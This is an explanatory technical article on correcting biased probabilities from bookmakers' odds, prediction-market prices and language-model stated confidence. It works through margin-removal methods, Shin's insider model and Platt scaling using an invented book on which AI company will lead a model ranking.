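# Recovering calibrated probabilities from biased odds on AI outcomes

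## Quoted odds, margins and what calibration means

Recalibration corrects stated probabilities so that they match how often events happen. Forecasters use it on weather predictions and medical risk scores, and the same methods can be applied to bets on artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of the year. The chance of such an outcome can be quoted as a bookmaker's odds, a price on a prediction market (an exchange where people trade contracts on future events) or a probability that a language model writes in its answer. Any of these quotes can lie between 0 and 1 and still be a poor probability, for reasons that depend on its source. Bookmakers build in a profit, traders leave a gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, and a language model's numbers may be too extreme or too near the middle.

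### Bookmakers' odds

Decimal odds are the number by which a winning bet multiplies the stake. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (Wheatcroft, 2020) gives the example of a £10 bet at odds of 2, which returns £20, including the stake. The inverse odds, 1 divided by the decimal odds, are the raw probability that the quote implies. If one team's win has odds of 3 and the other's has odds of 1.4, the inverse odds are 0.33 and 0.71.

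The inverse odds, 1/3 and 1/1.4, add up to about 1.05. If exactly one of the two results must happen, their probabilities have to sum to 1, so at least one of these inverse odds is too high. A set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen is a partition. The sum of the inverse odds over a partition is the booksum, and the amount by which it exceeds 1 is the margin (bettors also call it the overround). To collect £100 whichever team wins, a bettor must stake £33.33 at odds of 3 and £71.43 at odds of 1.4. The stakes total £104.76, so the bookmaker keeps £4.76.

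Comparing the sum of the inverse odds with 1 works only when exactly one outcome wins. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) therefore compares the sum with the number of outcomes that will succeed. For a bet on which two teams reach a final, fair inverse odds sum to 2.

### Contracts that pay $1

Traders on prediction markets buy and sell yes/no contracts. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so people commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Traders, rather than the exchange, set prices by posting offers that others accept, so at any moment there is one price for buying and another for selling.

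*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives a real example from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange. On 7 May 2025, six days before the official figure came out, traders could buy Yes on "April inflation above 0.3%" for 32 cents and No for 72 cents. Yes and No together always pay $1, so buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28. The 4-cent gap between 32 and 28 is the spread. Buying both sides cost $1.04, so the spread affects a trader in the same way as the margin affects a bettor. During the study period, Kalshi also charged the person accepting an offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at price P, before rounding up. This comes to 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and less at prices nearer 0 or $1.

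Anyone who wants a single number from such a market has to choose which price to use. Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on a blockchain, shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If those are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%, although nobody can trade at that price. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, it instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. For the Kalshi inflation contract, the midpoint was 30 cents and the last trade was at 28. A two-cent difference matters little for that contract, but it would be most of the quoted price of one trading near 3 cents.

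Some groups of contracts are not partitions. For example, Kalshi lists contracts on which phrases the chair of the US central bank will use at a press conference. Any number of these contracts can resolve Yes, so their prices have no correct sum.

### Probabilities that language models write out

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Researchers can read a confidence from these probabilities or ask the model for a percentage. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced the term "verbalized probability" for confidence that the model states in its output. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a statement such as "61%" or "medium confidence".

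They argued for the written number on the grounds that token probabilities measure the likelihood of a particular wording rather than of the claim itself. A true claim that a model could phrase in twenty ways may have a low token probability in each phrasing. Written probabilities are also available from any model that produces text, even if its owner keeps its internal numbers private. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that either kind of probability may be trustworthy while the other is not. Which is better remains unsettled, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with the measurement method, even on identical answers.

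Much of this literature concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is right. In a forecasting question, the number a model gives is the probability of an event in the world, as a market price is. The model's probability includes no bookmaker's margin, but if it gives separate probabilities for several outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, those probabilities may still sum to more or less than 1.

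### Calibration, and two ways to keep score

Quotes are calibrated when events quoted at 30% happen 30% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a poorly calibrated weather model, where it rains on only 70% of the days given a 90% chance of rain.

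Calibration is a property of many quotes, so one event that fails to happen after being quoted at 80% is almost no evidence against the person who quoted it. Calibration also doesn't require any skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counted the results of about 210,000 Kalshi contracts and found that 38.1% of the resolved ones ended in Yes. Someone who had quoted 38% on every contract would have been nearly perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used those quotes to tell which contracts were more likely to end in Yes.

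The usual direct measure, expected calibration error, sorts quotes into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and averages the gap between the mean quote and the observed frequency in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that a constant quote of the kind just described pushes the error towards zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the quote and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In Nizri and colleagues' rain example, the quote is 0.9 but it rains on only 70% of the days. That quote scores 0.01 on the days with rain and 0.81 on the others, for a mean of 0.25. A quote of 0.7 would have scored 0.09 and 0.49, for a mean of 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point error. The remaining 0.21 comes from not knowing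 which days will be wet, and recalibration cannot remove it. On these days, the overconfident forecast scores no better than a constant quote of 0.5, which also gets 0.25.

Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability quoted for the outcome that occurred, and again lower is better. With natural logarithms, a quote of 0.7 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. On the rainy days, the overconfident model's 90% forecast averages 0.76, which is worse than both a 70% forecast (0.61) and the coin toss (0.69). Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A quote of 0.99 scores 4.6 if the event does not happen, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by quoting the true probability.

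Most corrections to quotes work on the log-odds scale. Here, an event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds, written logit p, are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, so 30% has −0.85. Log-odds can take any value, so a correction can add to them or multiply them without producing a probability above 1 or below 0. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

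### Three faults and their cures

A booksum above 1 is the only common fault visible before bets settle. Any rule that makes the quotes sum to 1 removes it, though rules differ in how they divide the margin among the outcomes. Goto and colleagues call rules that need only the current quotes "odds-only methods". Fitted methods estimate a correction from past quotes and their outcomes.

Quotes that sum to exactly 1 can still be compressed, meaning too close to 50%. Events quoted at 80% then happen more than 80% of the time, and events quoted at 20% happen less than 20% of the time. Quotes that are too far from 50% are overconfident. In both cases the error changes sign at 50%, and detecting it on a single yes/no contract requires a record of outcomes.

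A shift is another kind of bias, in which the quotes are all too high or all too low. It resembles a margin, but it can persist even when the Yes and No prices of each contract sum to exactly $1. If traders overpay for Yes on every contract and underpay for No by the same amount, the sum does not change.

The favourite–longshot bias, the best-known bias in betting, mixes these faults. Quotes are too high for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too low for likely ones (favourites). Goto and colleagues trace the finding to Griffith's 1949 work and describe it in terms of losses: bettors tend to lose less on likelier outcomes. Suppose a longshot at decimal odds of 20 wins 3% of the time. Its inverse odds are 0.05, and its backers lose 40% of their money on average. Backers of a favourite that has odds of 1.25 and wins 78% of the time lose only 2.5%. The favourite's inverse odds, 0.80, are slightly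 above its true chance because they include part of the margin. Its quote is too low only relative to the rest of the book. In a market with two outcomes and no margin, the bias is the same as compression. Proposed causes of the bias range from a taste for risk to misjudged small probabilities.

### The recalibration formula

One formula handles compression and shift together:

p* = σ(a + b · logit p)

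Here p is the quote and p* is the corrected probability. The slope b stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and the intercept a moves them all up or down. An analyst estimates both by logistic regression, choosing the pair that gives the lowest log loss on past quotes with settled outcomes. A slope above 1 indicates compression. When a = 0 and b = 1, the correction leaves every quote unchanged.

The following table gives the corrected probability for three quotes under invented values of a and b.

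| Fault in the quotes | a | b | Quote 20% | Quote 50% | Quote 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Too far from 50% | 0 | 0.7 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| All too high | −0.5 | 1 | 13% | 38% | 71% |
| Too close to 50% and too high | −0.5 | 1.5 | 7% | 38% | 83% |

In the last row, the two faults nearly cancel at 80%, so someone who checked only the favourites would find little wrong. At 20% they add together, and the quote is almost three times the true frequency.

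The intercept, a, is easy to neglect, but it can change the corrected probability. Le illustrates the slope with a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before it settles. With b = 1.83 and no intercept, the corrected probability is about 83%, but Le notes that this requires an intercept near zero. With an intercept of −0.4, the same price would correct to 76%. Swapping Yes and No in every question reverses the sign of a and leaves b unchanged, so a fitted intercept is meaningful only where Yes has a consistent sense, as in questions that all ask whether something will happen by a certain date.

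Statisticians knew the idea long before machine learning researchers adopted it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the slope to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, who wrote that forecasts with a slope above 1 "do not vary enough". Most current papers call the two-parameter version Platt scaling, after John Platt. Platt applied it to raw classifier scores, which can be any real number, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that probabilities need the logit step first. Papers also use different letters for the parameters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) both apply the formula to probabilities from language models, with a as the slope and b as the intercept.

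With the intercept at zero the formula takes a form that looks quite different. Since logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), multiplying it by b raises that ratio to the power b:

σ(b · logit p) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^b) = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, uses this derivation to show that extremizing is a special case of Platt scaling. Extremizing means moving probabilities away from 50%, and researchers have mostly used it on averages of many people's forecasts, which tend to be too cautious. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) identifies the right-hand expression as the Karmarkar equation, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) traces its use back to 1978. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues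 popularized for neural networks, multiplies a network's log-scale scores by one constant. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is the same as raising each probability to a power and dividing by the total. For two outcomes, extremizing, temperature scaling and raising to a power then normalising are therefore the same map, which is Platt scaling without its intercept.

The two formulas give different results when there are more than two outcomes. For example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and a power of 2, squaring all four and dividing by the sum of the squares raises the leader from 0.40 to 0.53. The two-outcome formula treats the leader as a separate yes/no question and lowers it to 0.31, because 0.40 is below one half. Applying that formula to each outcome gives four numbers that sum to only 0.53. A slope estimated on yes/no contracts therefore cannot be used unchanged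 in the other formula.

The formula also assumes that the error follows one smooth curve. Isotonic regression drops that assumption and fits a step function that never decreases as the quote rises, choosing the steps to minimize the squared difference from past outcomes. With enough data, this can improve the forecasts. On an Australian weather dataset with 145,461 rows, Nizri and colleagues started from a network with a Brier score of 0.153, which Platt scaling lowered to 0.147 and isotonic regression to 0.142. With a few dozen settled questions, the steps mostly follow noise, and the two-parameter formula is safer. Le used isotonic regression to check the fitted slopes. At a price of 75 cents, it gave 89% for politics and 69% for weather, consistent with those slopes.

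### An invented book on four AI companies

Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on which of four companies will have the top-ranked AI model on a certain date, and exactly one of them must win. The companies and the numbers are invented.

| Company | Decimal odds | Inverse odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 8.33 | 0.12 |
| D | 16.67 | 0.06 |
| Booksum | | 1.08 |

A bettor who wants £100 back whichever company wins must stake £60, £30, £12 and £6, or £108 in all, so the margin is 0.08. The four quotes alone don't show how that margin is divided among the companies' odds, and we can't estimate a slope or an intercept from them without a record of settled bets.

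## Models of why quoted odds are biased and the correction each implies

The invented book on four AI companies has inverse odds of 0.60, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, with a booksum of 1.08. Each odds-only method removes the 0.08 margin using its own assumption about how the bookmaker spread it among the companies. In the formulas below, r is an outcome's inverse odds, p its probability, S the booksum and n the number of outcomes.

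### Formulas that divide up the margin

The proportional method divides each company's inverse odds, r, by the booksum, S, so p = r / S. This gives the four companies probabilities of 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056. If these are correct, bettors lose on average the same share of their stake on every company, 1 − 1/1.08, or 7.4%.

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, derive this rule from competition. Suppose a bookmaker's costs and normal profit take a fixed share k of each pound staked. A £1 bet at decimal odds O on an outcome with probability p pays out pO on average, so competition forces 1 − pO = k for every outcome. If a bookmaker kept more than k on longshots, a rival could offer slightly better odds on them and take the business. All the inverse odds are therefore too high by the same factor. The odds in this model don't depend on whether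 bettors love risk or misjudge small chances.

The additive method subtracts the same amount from each inverse odds: p = r − (S − 1)/n. For the four companies, that amount is 0.02, which leaves 0.58, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.04. Company D's inverse odds are then 50% higher than its probability, while A's are only 3% higher. Matter of Stats, a sports-forecasting website, describes why a bookmaker might price this way. If its estimate of every team's chance could be wrong by the same number of percentage points, it needs the same safety margin on each. As a share of the team's chance, the margin on a 10% outsider is then nine times the margin on a 90% favourite.

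Subtraction can produce negative probabilities. If a fifth company were added to the book at odds of 100, the margin would be 0.09, and the method would subtract 0.018 from each company's inverse odds. The fifth company's inverse odds would be only 0.01, so its probability would come out at −0.8%.

The power method avoids negative numbers by raising each inverse odds to the same power, p = r^k, with k chosen so that the results sum to 1. Here k is about 1.078 and the probabilities are 0.577, 0.273, 0.102 and 0.048. The method assumes that each halving of an outcome's chance divides its inverse odds by a constant factor, about 1.90 in this book instead of 2, so inverse odds overstate unlikely outcomes by a larger factor. Because this version uses only the odds, k has to both correct that bias and remove the margin. Goto and colleagues also propose a fitted version, which estimates the power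 from past results and then divides by the total to remove any remaining margin.

The odds-ratio method divides r / (1 − r) by a constant, about 1.142 for this book. The resulting probabilities are 0.568, 0.273, 0.107 and 0.053. On the log-odds scale, this is the recalibration formula with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.133. It would be the right correction if the bookmaker kept a fixed fraction of every winner's profit. A £1 bet on D at 16.67 wins £15.67 on top of the stake. At fair odds for a 5.3% chance, it would win £17.90, so the bookmaker keeps an eighth of the profit. It keeps the same fraction on the other three companies.

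Goto and colleagues' own odds-only method assumes that bookmakers add the margin to protect themselves against errors in their estimates. The usual standard error of a proportion r estimated from N observations is √(r(1 − r)/N). They replace N with the number of bets on an outcome and assume that this number is proportional to r, which simplifies the formula to √(1 − r). The four standard errors are 0.632, 0.837, 0.938 and 0.970, which sum to 3.377. Dividing the margin of 0.08 by that sum gives 0.0237, the number of standard errors to subtract from each quote. The resulting probabilities are 0.585, 0.280, 0.098 and 0.037, so the longshot loses more than the favourite even in absolute terms. If any probability would be negative, the method uses the proportional rule instead. That happened in fewer than 0.1% of 90,014 football matches, which have only three outcomes, but the fifth company above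 would trigger this switch.

The assumption about N comes from the idea of a balanced book. A bookmaker who wants the same profit whichever outcome wins needs stakes proportional to inverse odds, so that stake times odds is equal across outcomes. Real bookmakers don't seem to work this way. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) cites court records of illegal New York bookmakers who took large positions on single events, and a study of football bets in which nearly all the money was on one side. The number of bets is a strange substitute for a sample size, since a thousand bets on a team are not a thousand observations of it playing. The formula may still work well, but its derivation is a weak reason to trust it.

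### Shin's bookmaker and the bettors who know the result

The economist Hyun Song Shin modelled a bookmaker who loses money to people with inside information. *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) uses bookmakers' margins to infer how much insider betting there was. Inverting the same model recovers probabilities from the quoted odds.

Let the total amount staked be 1. A share z comes from insiders, who know the result and back the winner. Everyone else is certain of one outcome or another, and the share of them who back outcome i equals its true probability, pᵢ. If i wins, the bookmaker owes the decimal odds, 1/rᵢ, on stakes of z + (1 − z)pᵢ. The expected payout is therefore the sum over all outcomes of wᵢ / rᵢ, where

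wᵢ = z·pᵢ + (1 − z)·pᵢ²

The bookmaker wants to minimise this payout but can't let the booksum exceed S, because of competition or the terms of a licence. At the minimum, moving a little margin from one outcome to another no longer reduces the payout, so wᵢ / rᵢ² is the same for every outcome. The inverse odds are then proportional to √wᵢ. Since they add up to S, each one equals S·√wᵢ / W, where W is the sum of all the √wᵢ, and the expected payout is W² / S.

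Shin's last assumption is that the bookmaker makes no profit, so the payout equals the 1 taken in and W² = S. The inverse odds become √S·√wᵢ. Squaring them and dividing by S gives

rᵢ² / S = z·pᵢ + (1 − z)·pᵢ²

This is a quadratic equation in pᵢ with one positive solution:

pᵢ = (√(z² + 4(1 − z)·rᵢ² / S) − z) / (2(1 − z))

A computer tries values of z until the probabilities sum to 1. For the four companies, z is about 0.028 and the probabilities are 0.571, 0.279, 0.104 and 0.046.

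Bets on longshots lose more because few ordinary bettors make them. The insiders' 2.8% of the money makes up about 38% of the winning stakes if D wins, but only 5% if A wins. The bookmaker therefore needs more protection on D, and gets it by shortening D's odds.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Average loss on A | Average loss on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 7% | 7% |
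| Odds-ratio | 0.568 | 0.273 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 5% | 12% |
| Power | 0.577 | 0.273 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 4% | 20% |
| Shin | 0.571 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 5% | 23% |
| Additive | 0.580 | 0.280 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 3% | 33% |
| Equal standard errors | 0.585 | 0.280 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 2% | 38% |

The estimates for A differ by at most three percentage points. The highest estimate for D is one and a half times the lowest, so the choice of formula matters mainly for longshots. Only settled bets can show which formula is most accurate.

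With two outcomes, Shin's method and the additive method are the same. Write Shin's equation for both outcomes and subtract one from the other:

(r₁² − r₂²) / S = z(p₁ − p₂) + (1 − z)(p₁² − p₂²)

The left side equals (r₁ − r₂)(r₁ + r₂) / S, which is r₁ − r₂ because r₁ + r₂ = S. The right side equals (p₁ − p₂)(z + (1 − z)(p₁ + p₂)), which is p₁ − p₂ because the probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities therefore differ by the same amount as the inverse odds, so subtracting half the margin from each inverse odds gives its probability. This correction doesn't require calculating the insider share.

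Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, established this equivalence with algebra software. They compared seven ways of converting American two-team odds and found that these produce only three distinct sets of probabilities. In one of their examples, a college basketball game with decimal odds of about 1.087 and 9.9, the proportional method gives the underdog a 9.9% chance of winning and Shin's method gives 9.1%. They knew of no evidence that bookmakers divide the margin in either way, and suggested choosing between the two methods by forecast accuracy.

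The equivalence also applies to exchange prices. For the Kalshi inflation contract, with Yes at 32 cents and No at 72, subtracting half of the 4-cent excess from each price gives 30% for Yes, which is the midpoint. Anyone who uses the midpoint is therefore already using both the additive method and Shin's. The proportional method would give 30.8%. For a contract with Yes at 3 cents and No at 99, the additive and Shin methods would give 2%, and the proportional method 2.9%.

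Shin's insider share is hard to take literally, because the model assumes that bookmakers keep none of the money bet and so attributes the whole margin to insiders. According to Whelan, Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% of the money bet with its UK and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. If there are no insiders but the bookmaker makes a profit, the model's equations give inverse odds of exactly S·pᵢ, and the proportional method is correct. Shin's formula would still give an insider share of 2.8% in the four-company book and lower D's probability from 5.6% to 4.6%.

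In Whelan's data on 84,230 football matches, the estimated insider share had a correlation of 0.99 with the booksum. The correlation in tennis was 0.97. The estimated insider share in football averaged 3.5%, even though an insider who won every bet would have earned an average of 176% per bet, while professional betting firms reportedly aim for 1 to 3%.

Insiders may matter more in horse racing, where stable staff can know things the public doesn't. *Optimal Determination of Bookmakers' Betting Odds* allowed for costs and monopoly profits and still estimated that people with inside information placed 3.1 to 3.7% of the bets on 1,696 Irish races in 1993. Staff at AI companies could have a similar advantage, but a margin alone wouldn't show how much they were betting.

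Goto and colleagues raise a different objection to Shin's model. They prove that the booksum approaches 1 as the insider share approaches zero, and infer that markets with small margins should have less accurate odds, since fewer insiders correct them. But they find no significant correlation between booksum and accuracy. This is weak evidence against the model, because Shin's bookmaker knows the true probabilities from the start and doesn't learn them from insiders' bets.

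### A bookmaker without competitors

A favourite–longshot bias can also appear when nobody has inside information. Hegarty and Whelan assume that bettors disagree about a team's chances but are right on average, and that each person bets only if the odds look at least fair to them. Suppose a favourite has a true chance of 70%, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half would back the favourite and half the longshot. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, only 11% of the bettors still back the favourite, but 33% still back the longshot. Because demand for longshots falls less when odds are cut, a bookmaker with no competitors can profit by cutting longshot odds by a larger percentage than favourite odds.

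If estimates are spread evenly within σ on either side of the true probability and the bookmaker has no costs, the most profitable odds satisfy

r² = p² + σp

With σ = 0.1, an outcome with an 80% chance gets decimal odds of 1.18 instead of 1.25, which is 6% worse than fair. An outcome with a 20% chance gets 4.08 instead of 5, which is 18% worse. The implied correction is p = (√(σ² + 4r²) − σ) / 2. Assuming equal disagreement about each of the four companies, σ is about 0.043 and the probabilities are 0.579, 0.279, 0.100 and 0.042.

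Dividing both sides of Shin's equation by 1 − z gives the same form, with z / (1 − z) in place of σ. We therefore can't tell from a set of odds whether the bookmaker fears insiders or is exploiting disagreement.

Hegarty and Whelan tested their model on more than 80,000 European football matches. They found the bias in bets on a home win, draw or away win, where the main bookmakers rarely compete on price and often restrict customers who look for the best odds. Competing bookmakers sell handicap bets on the same matches to professional gamblers, and those bets did not show the bias. The proportional method therefore suits the handicap odds, but the win-draw-loss odds need a correction that lowers longshots' probabilities by more.

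The size of the correction depends on what bettors know. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, studied a bookmaker whose ordinary customers know nothing useful. In that model, the ratio of two outcomes' inverse odds is the square root of the ratio of their true probabilities, so chances of 90% and 10% look like three to one. Squaring the inverse odds and dividing by the sum of the squares reverses this, and would give company A 77% and company D less than 1%. But the model also implies decimal odds of 1.41 on each side of an even match, a margin of 41% even without insiders or costs, so a book with a margin of 8% can't have come from such a market.

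### Quotes that already sum to 1

All six formulas estimate the bias from the margin, so they return the quotes unchanged when S = 1. The additive method then subtracts nothing, the power and the odds-ratio constant are both 1, and Shin's insider share is 0. If an exchange quoted the four companies at 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056 and company D's true chance were 4%, all six formulas would still put it at 5.6%.

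These corrections can also be too large. A second bookmaker with higher costs might quote odds in the same proportions but with a margin of 0.16. The additive method would then put D at 2.4%, compared with 4% from the original odds, although the two bookmakers agree about the companies' relative chances.

The bias can arise without a bookmaker's margin. On Kalshi, the Yes and No prices in a single trade sum to exactly $1, yet Bürgi and colleagues found that cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. In their model, disagreement among traders explains part of this pattern, but they also had to assume that traders slightly overestimate small probabilities to match the losses of both those who post offers and those who accept them.

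### Love of risk or misjudged chances

The largest body of evidence on bettors' motives comes from American racetracks, where the track pools all bets, takes a share, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) studied all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001 in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*. Betting at random lost 23% of the stake, backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5%, and backing horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

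One explanation is that bettors know the chances but enjoy risk, so they accept worse returns for a shot at a big win. Alternatively, they may be indifferent to risk but treat tiny chances as larger than they are. Bets on the winner of a race can't separate these explanations, because any pattern of returns fits either a curve of how much bettors value large prizes or a curve of how they distort probabilities.

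Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at exactas, which are bets on the first two horses in order. If bettors misjudge chances, the gross return on an exacta should be the gross return on the first horse to win multiplied by the gross return on the second to come next. If bettors love risk, the price also depends on the size of the combined prize. For example, win bets on a 4-to-1 horse and a 9-to-1 horse lose about the same share of the stake on average. If bettors misjudge chances, an exacta on the two horses should therefore lose about the same on average in either order. If they love risk, it should lose more when the 9-to-1 horse has to finish first, because that bet pays more and is riskier. The misjudgment theory predicted actual exacta prices better.

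The two theories imply the same correction for a single yes/no question because both start from the same record of odds and results. The choice between them matters when combining quotes, for example to price a bet that one company will lead an AI ranking and another will come second.

Snowberg and Wolfers found that a one-parameter curve by Drazen Prelec fits the racetrack data closely. If a bettor perceives a true probability p as π, then ln π = −(−ln p)^0.928. Reversing it gives a correction:

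p = exp(−(−ln π)^(1/0.928))

A quote of 1% becomes 0.6%, 5% becomes 3.8% and 90% becomes 91.5%. The curve crosses the diagonal at 37% rather than 50%, so applying it to both sides of an even contract gives 51% for each, and the results need rescaling. In the four-company book, dividing out the margin, applying the curve and then rescaling gives 0.581, 0.277, 0.099 and 0.044. Quotes that already summed to 1 would change in the same way. The 0.928 describes horse bettors, so another market would need its own estimate from settled bets.

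*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* attributes the bias to bettors' private information rather than to errors of judgment. Each bettor has some private information about the race and must bet before seeing the final odds. If a horse is heavily backed, many bettors must have had good news about it, so its chance of winning is higher than the final odds imply. Likewise, a longshot's chance is lower than its odds imply, because few bettors had good news about it. The bias would disappear if bettors could revise their bets after seeing the final odds. Traders on an exchange can keep trading after a price moves, so this theory gives little reason to correct exchange prices.

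### Traders with different beliefs

People often describe an exchange price as what the market believes, which raises the question of how a price relates to the beliefs of individual traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which the price equals the average belief. Suppose that each trader's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard way to model caution about losses. At price P, a trader with wealth y who thinks the event has probability q wants to buy

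y(q − P) / (P(1 − P))

contracts, with a negative number meaning a sale. Purchases and sales must balance, so these amounts add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves P equal to the average of q, weighted by wealth. Two equally rich traders with beliefs of 20% and 60% produce a price of 40 cents. If the more optimistic one is three times as rich, the price is 50 cents.

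The economist Charles Manski showed how far a price can be from traders' average belief if they ignore risk and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three Yes contracts but only one and a half No contracts. The two sides must hold equal numbers, so a third of the money has to be on Yes. In general, if wealth is unrelated to beliefs, a share P of traders believe the chance is above the price P, and the rest believe it is below. The average belief is lowest, at P², if the optimists all put the chance at P and the pessimists all put it at 0. It is highest, at 2P − P², if the optimists all put the chance at 1 and the pessimists all put it at P. A price of 30 cents is therefore consistent with an average belief anywhere from 9% to 51%.

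Wolfers and Zitzewitz think these bounds result from extreme assumptions. They calculated prices for several levels of caution, with beliefs spread over 10 percentage points, and the price was usually within one point of the average belief. The gap grew when beliefs were more dispersed and when the event was very likely or very unlikely. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and 62% of people in polls expected him to win. The average belief consistent with both figures was close to 55% under all the belief distributions and attitudes to risk that they tried.

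The direction of any error depends on traders' attitudes to risk. Traders who are less cautious than those with logarithmic utility push prices towards 50 cents, so the recalibration formula needs a slope above 1. More cautious traders push prices towards $0 or $1, so it needs a slope below 1. An analyst who doesn't know how cautious the traders are needs past results to choose between these corrections. Even a price that equals the average belief may be miscalibrated, because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

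### Fees

*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) adds fees to the logarithmic model and assumes that beliefs are right on average. Traders stay out unless their expected gain covers the fee, so the people whose beliefs are closest to the truth don't trade. The price stays near the true probability if the more extreme views on each side roughly cancel out.

In Whelan's calculations, a flat fee of one cent pushed prices for the least likely events about 15% below their true probabilities. Kalshi's fee, which shrinks as the price approaches 0 or $1, lowered prices by no more than about 3%, so a contract on an event with a 5% chance would cost at least about 4.85 cents. Charging a fixed percentage of winnings also made longshots slightly too cheap, while charging Kalshi's fee only to winners made them too expensive.

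Buyers of longshots still lose the largest share of their money under most of these schemes, because a fee is large relative to the price of a cheap contract. With the flat one-cent fee, their losses approached 25%. Traders' returns after fees can therefore show a favourite–longshot bias even when the prices have no bias or a small one in the opposite direction. A correction for fees alone would raise most longshot prices a little, so analysts should measure the bias from prices and outcomes, without including fees.

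### Money locked up until the question settles

Prices of contracts that settle years from now can also be wrong because betting against an event ties up money that could earn interest. Suppose everyone knows that an event can't happen, and the contract on it settles in three years. Selling Yes at 11 cents amounts to buying No for 89 cents and receiving $1 at the end. In a bank account that pays 4% a year, 89 cents would also grow to about $1 (0.89 × 1.04³). The seller gains nothing over leaving the money in the bank, so the price can stay at 11 cents even though the event is impossible.

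The price of an impossible event can be as high as 1 − 1 / (1 + i)^T, where i is the interest rate and T is the number of years left. At 4%, this limit is 0.3 cents for a month, 1.9 cents for six months, 3.8 cents for a year and 17.8 cents for five years. The price could therefore drift from 11 cents to zero over three years without any news.

Buyers of Yes also have to wait for their money, so likely events can be priced too low. Write p for the event's true probability and d for the present value of a dollar paid at settlement, which is 0.889 in this example. A trader who is indifferent to risk buys Yes only if it costs less than dp, and buys No only if Yes costs more than 1 − d(1 − p). Between these prices, neither trade earns more than leaving the money in the bank. The range is 44 to 56 cents for an event with a 50% chance, and 89 cents to $1 for a certain one. A price of 11 cents is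 therefore compatible with any true probability from 0 to about 12%.

If the price sits in the middle of its range, the correction is p = 0.5 + (P − 0.5) / d. This converts a price of 30 cents to a probability of 27.5%, and 11 cents to about 6%. The correction requires an interest rate and a date but no past results. However, the middle of the range is only a convenient guess. The correction would be unnecessary on an exchange that paid market interest on the money behind each contract. Bürgi and colleagues note that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen used the cost of waiting to explain prices on InTrade, an earlier exchange where longshots were too expensive well before closing but not near it.

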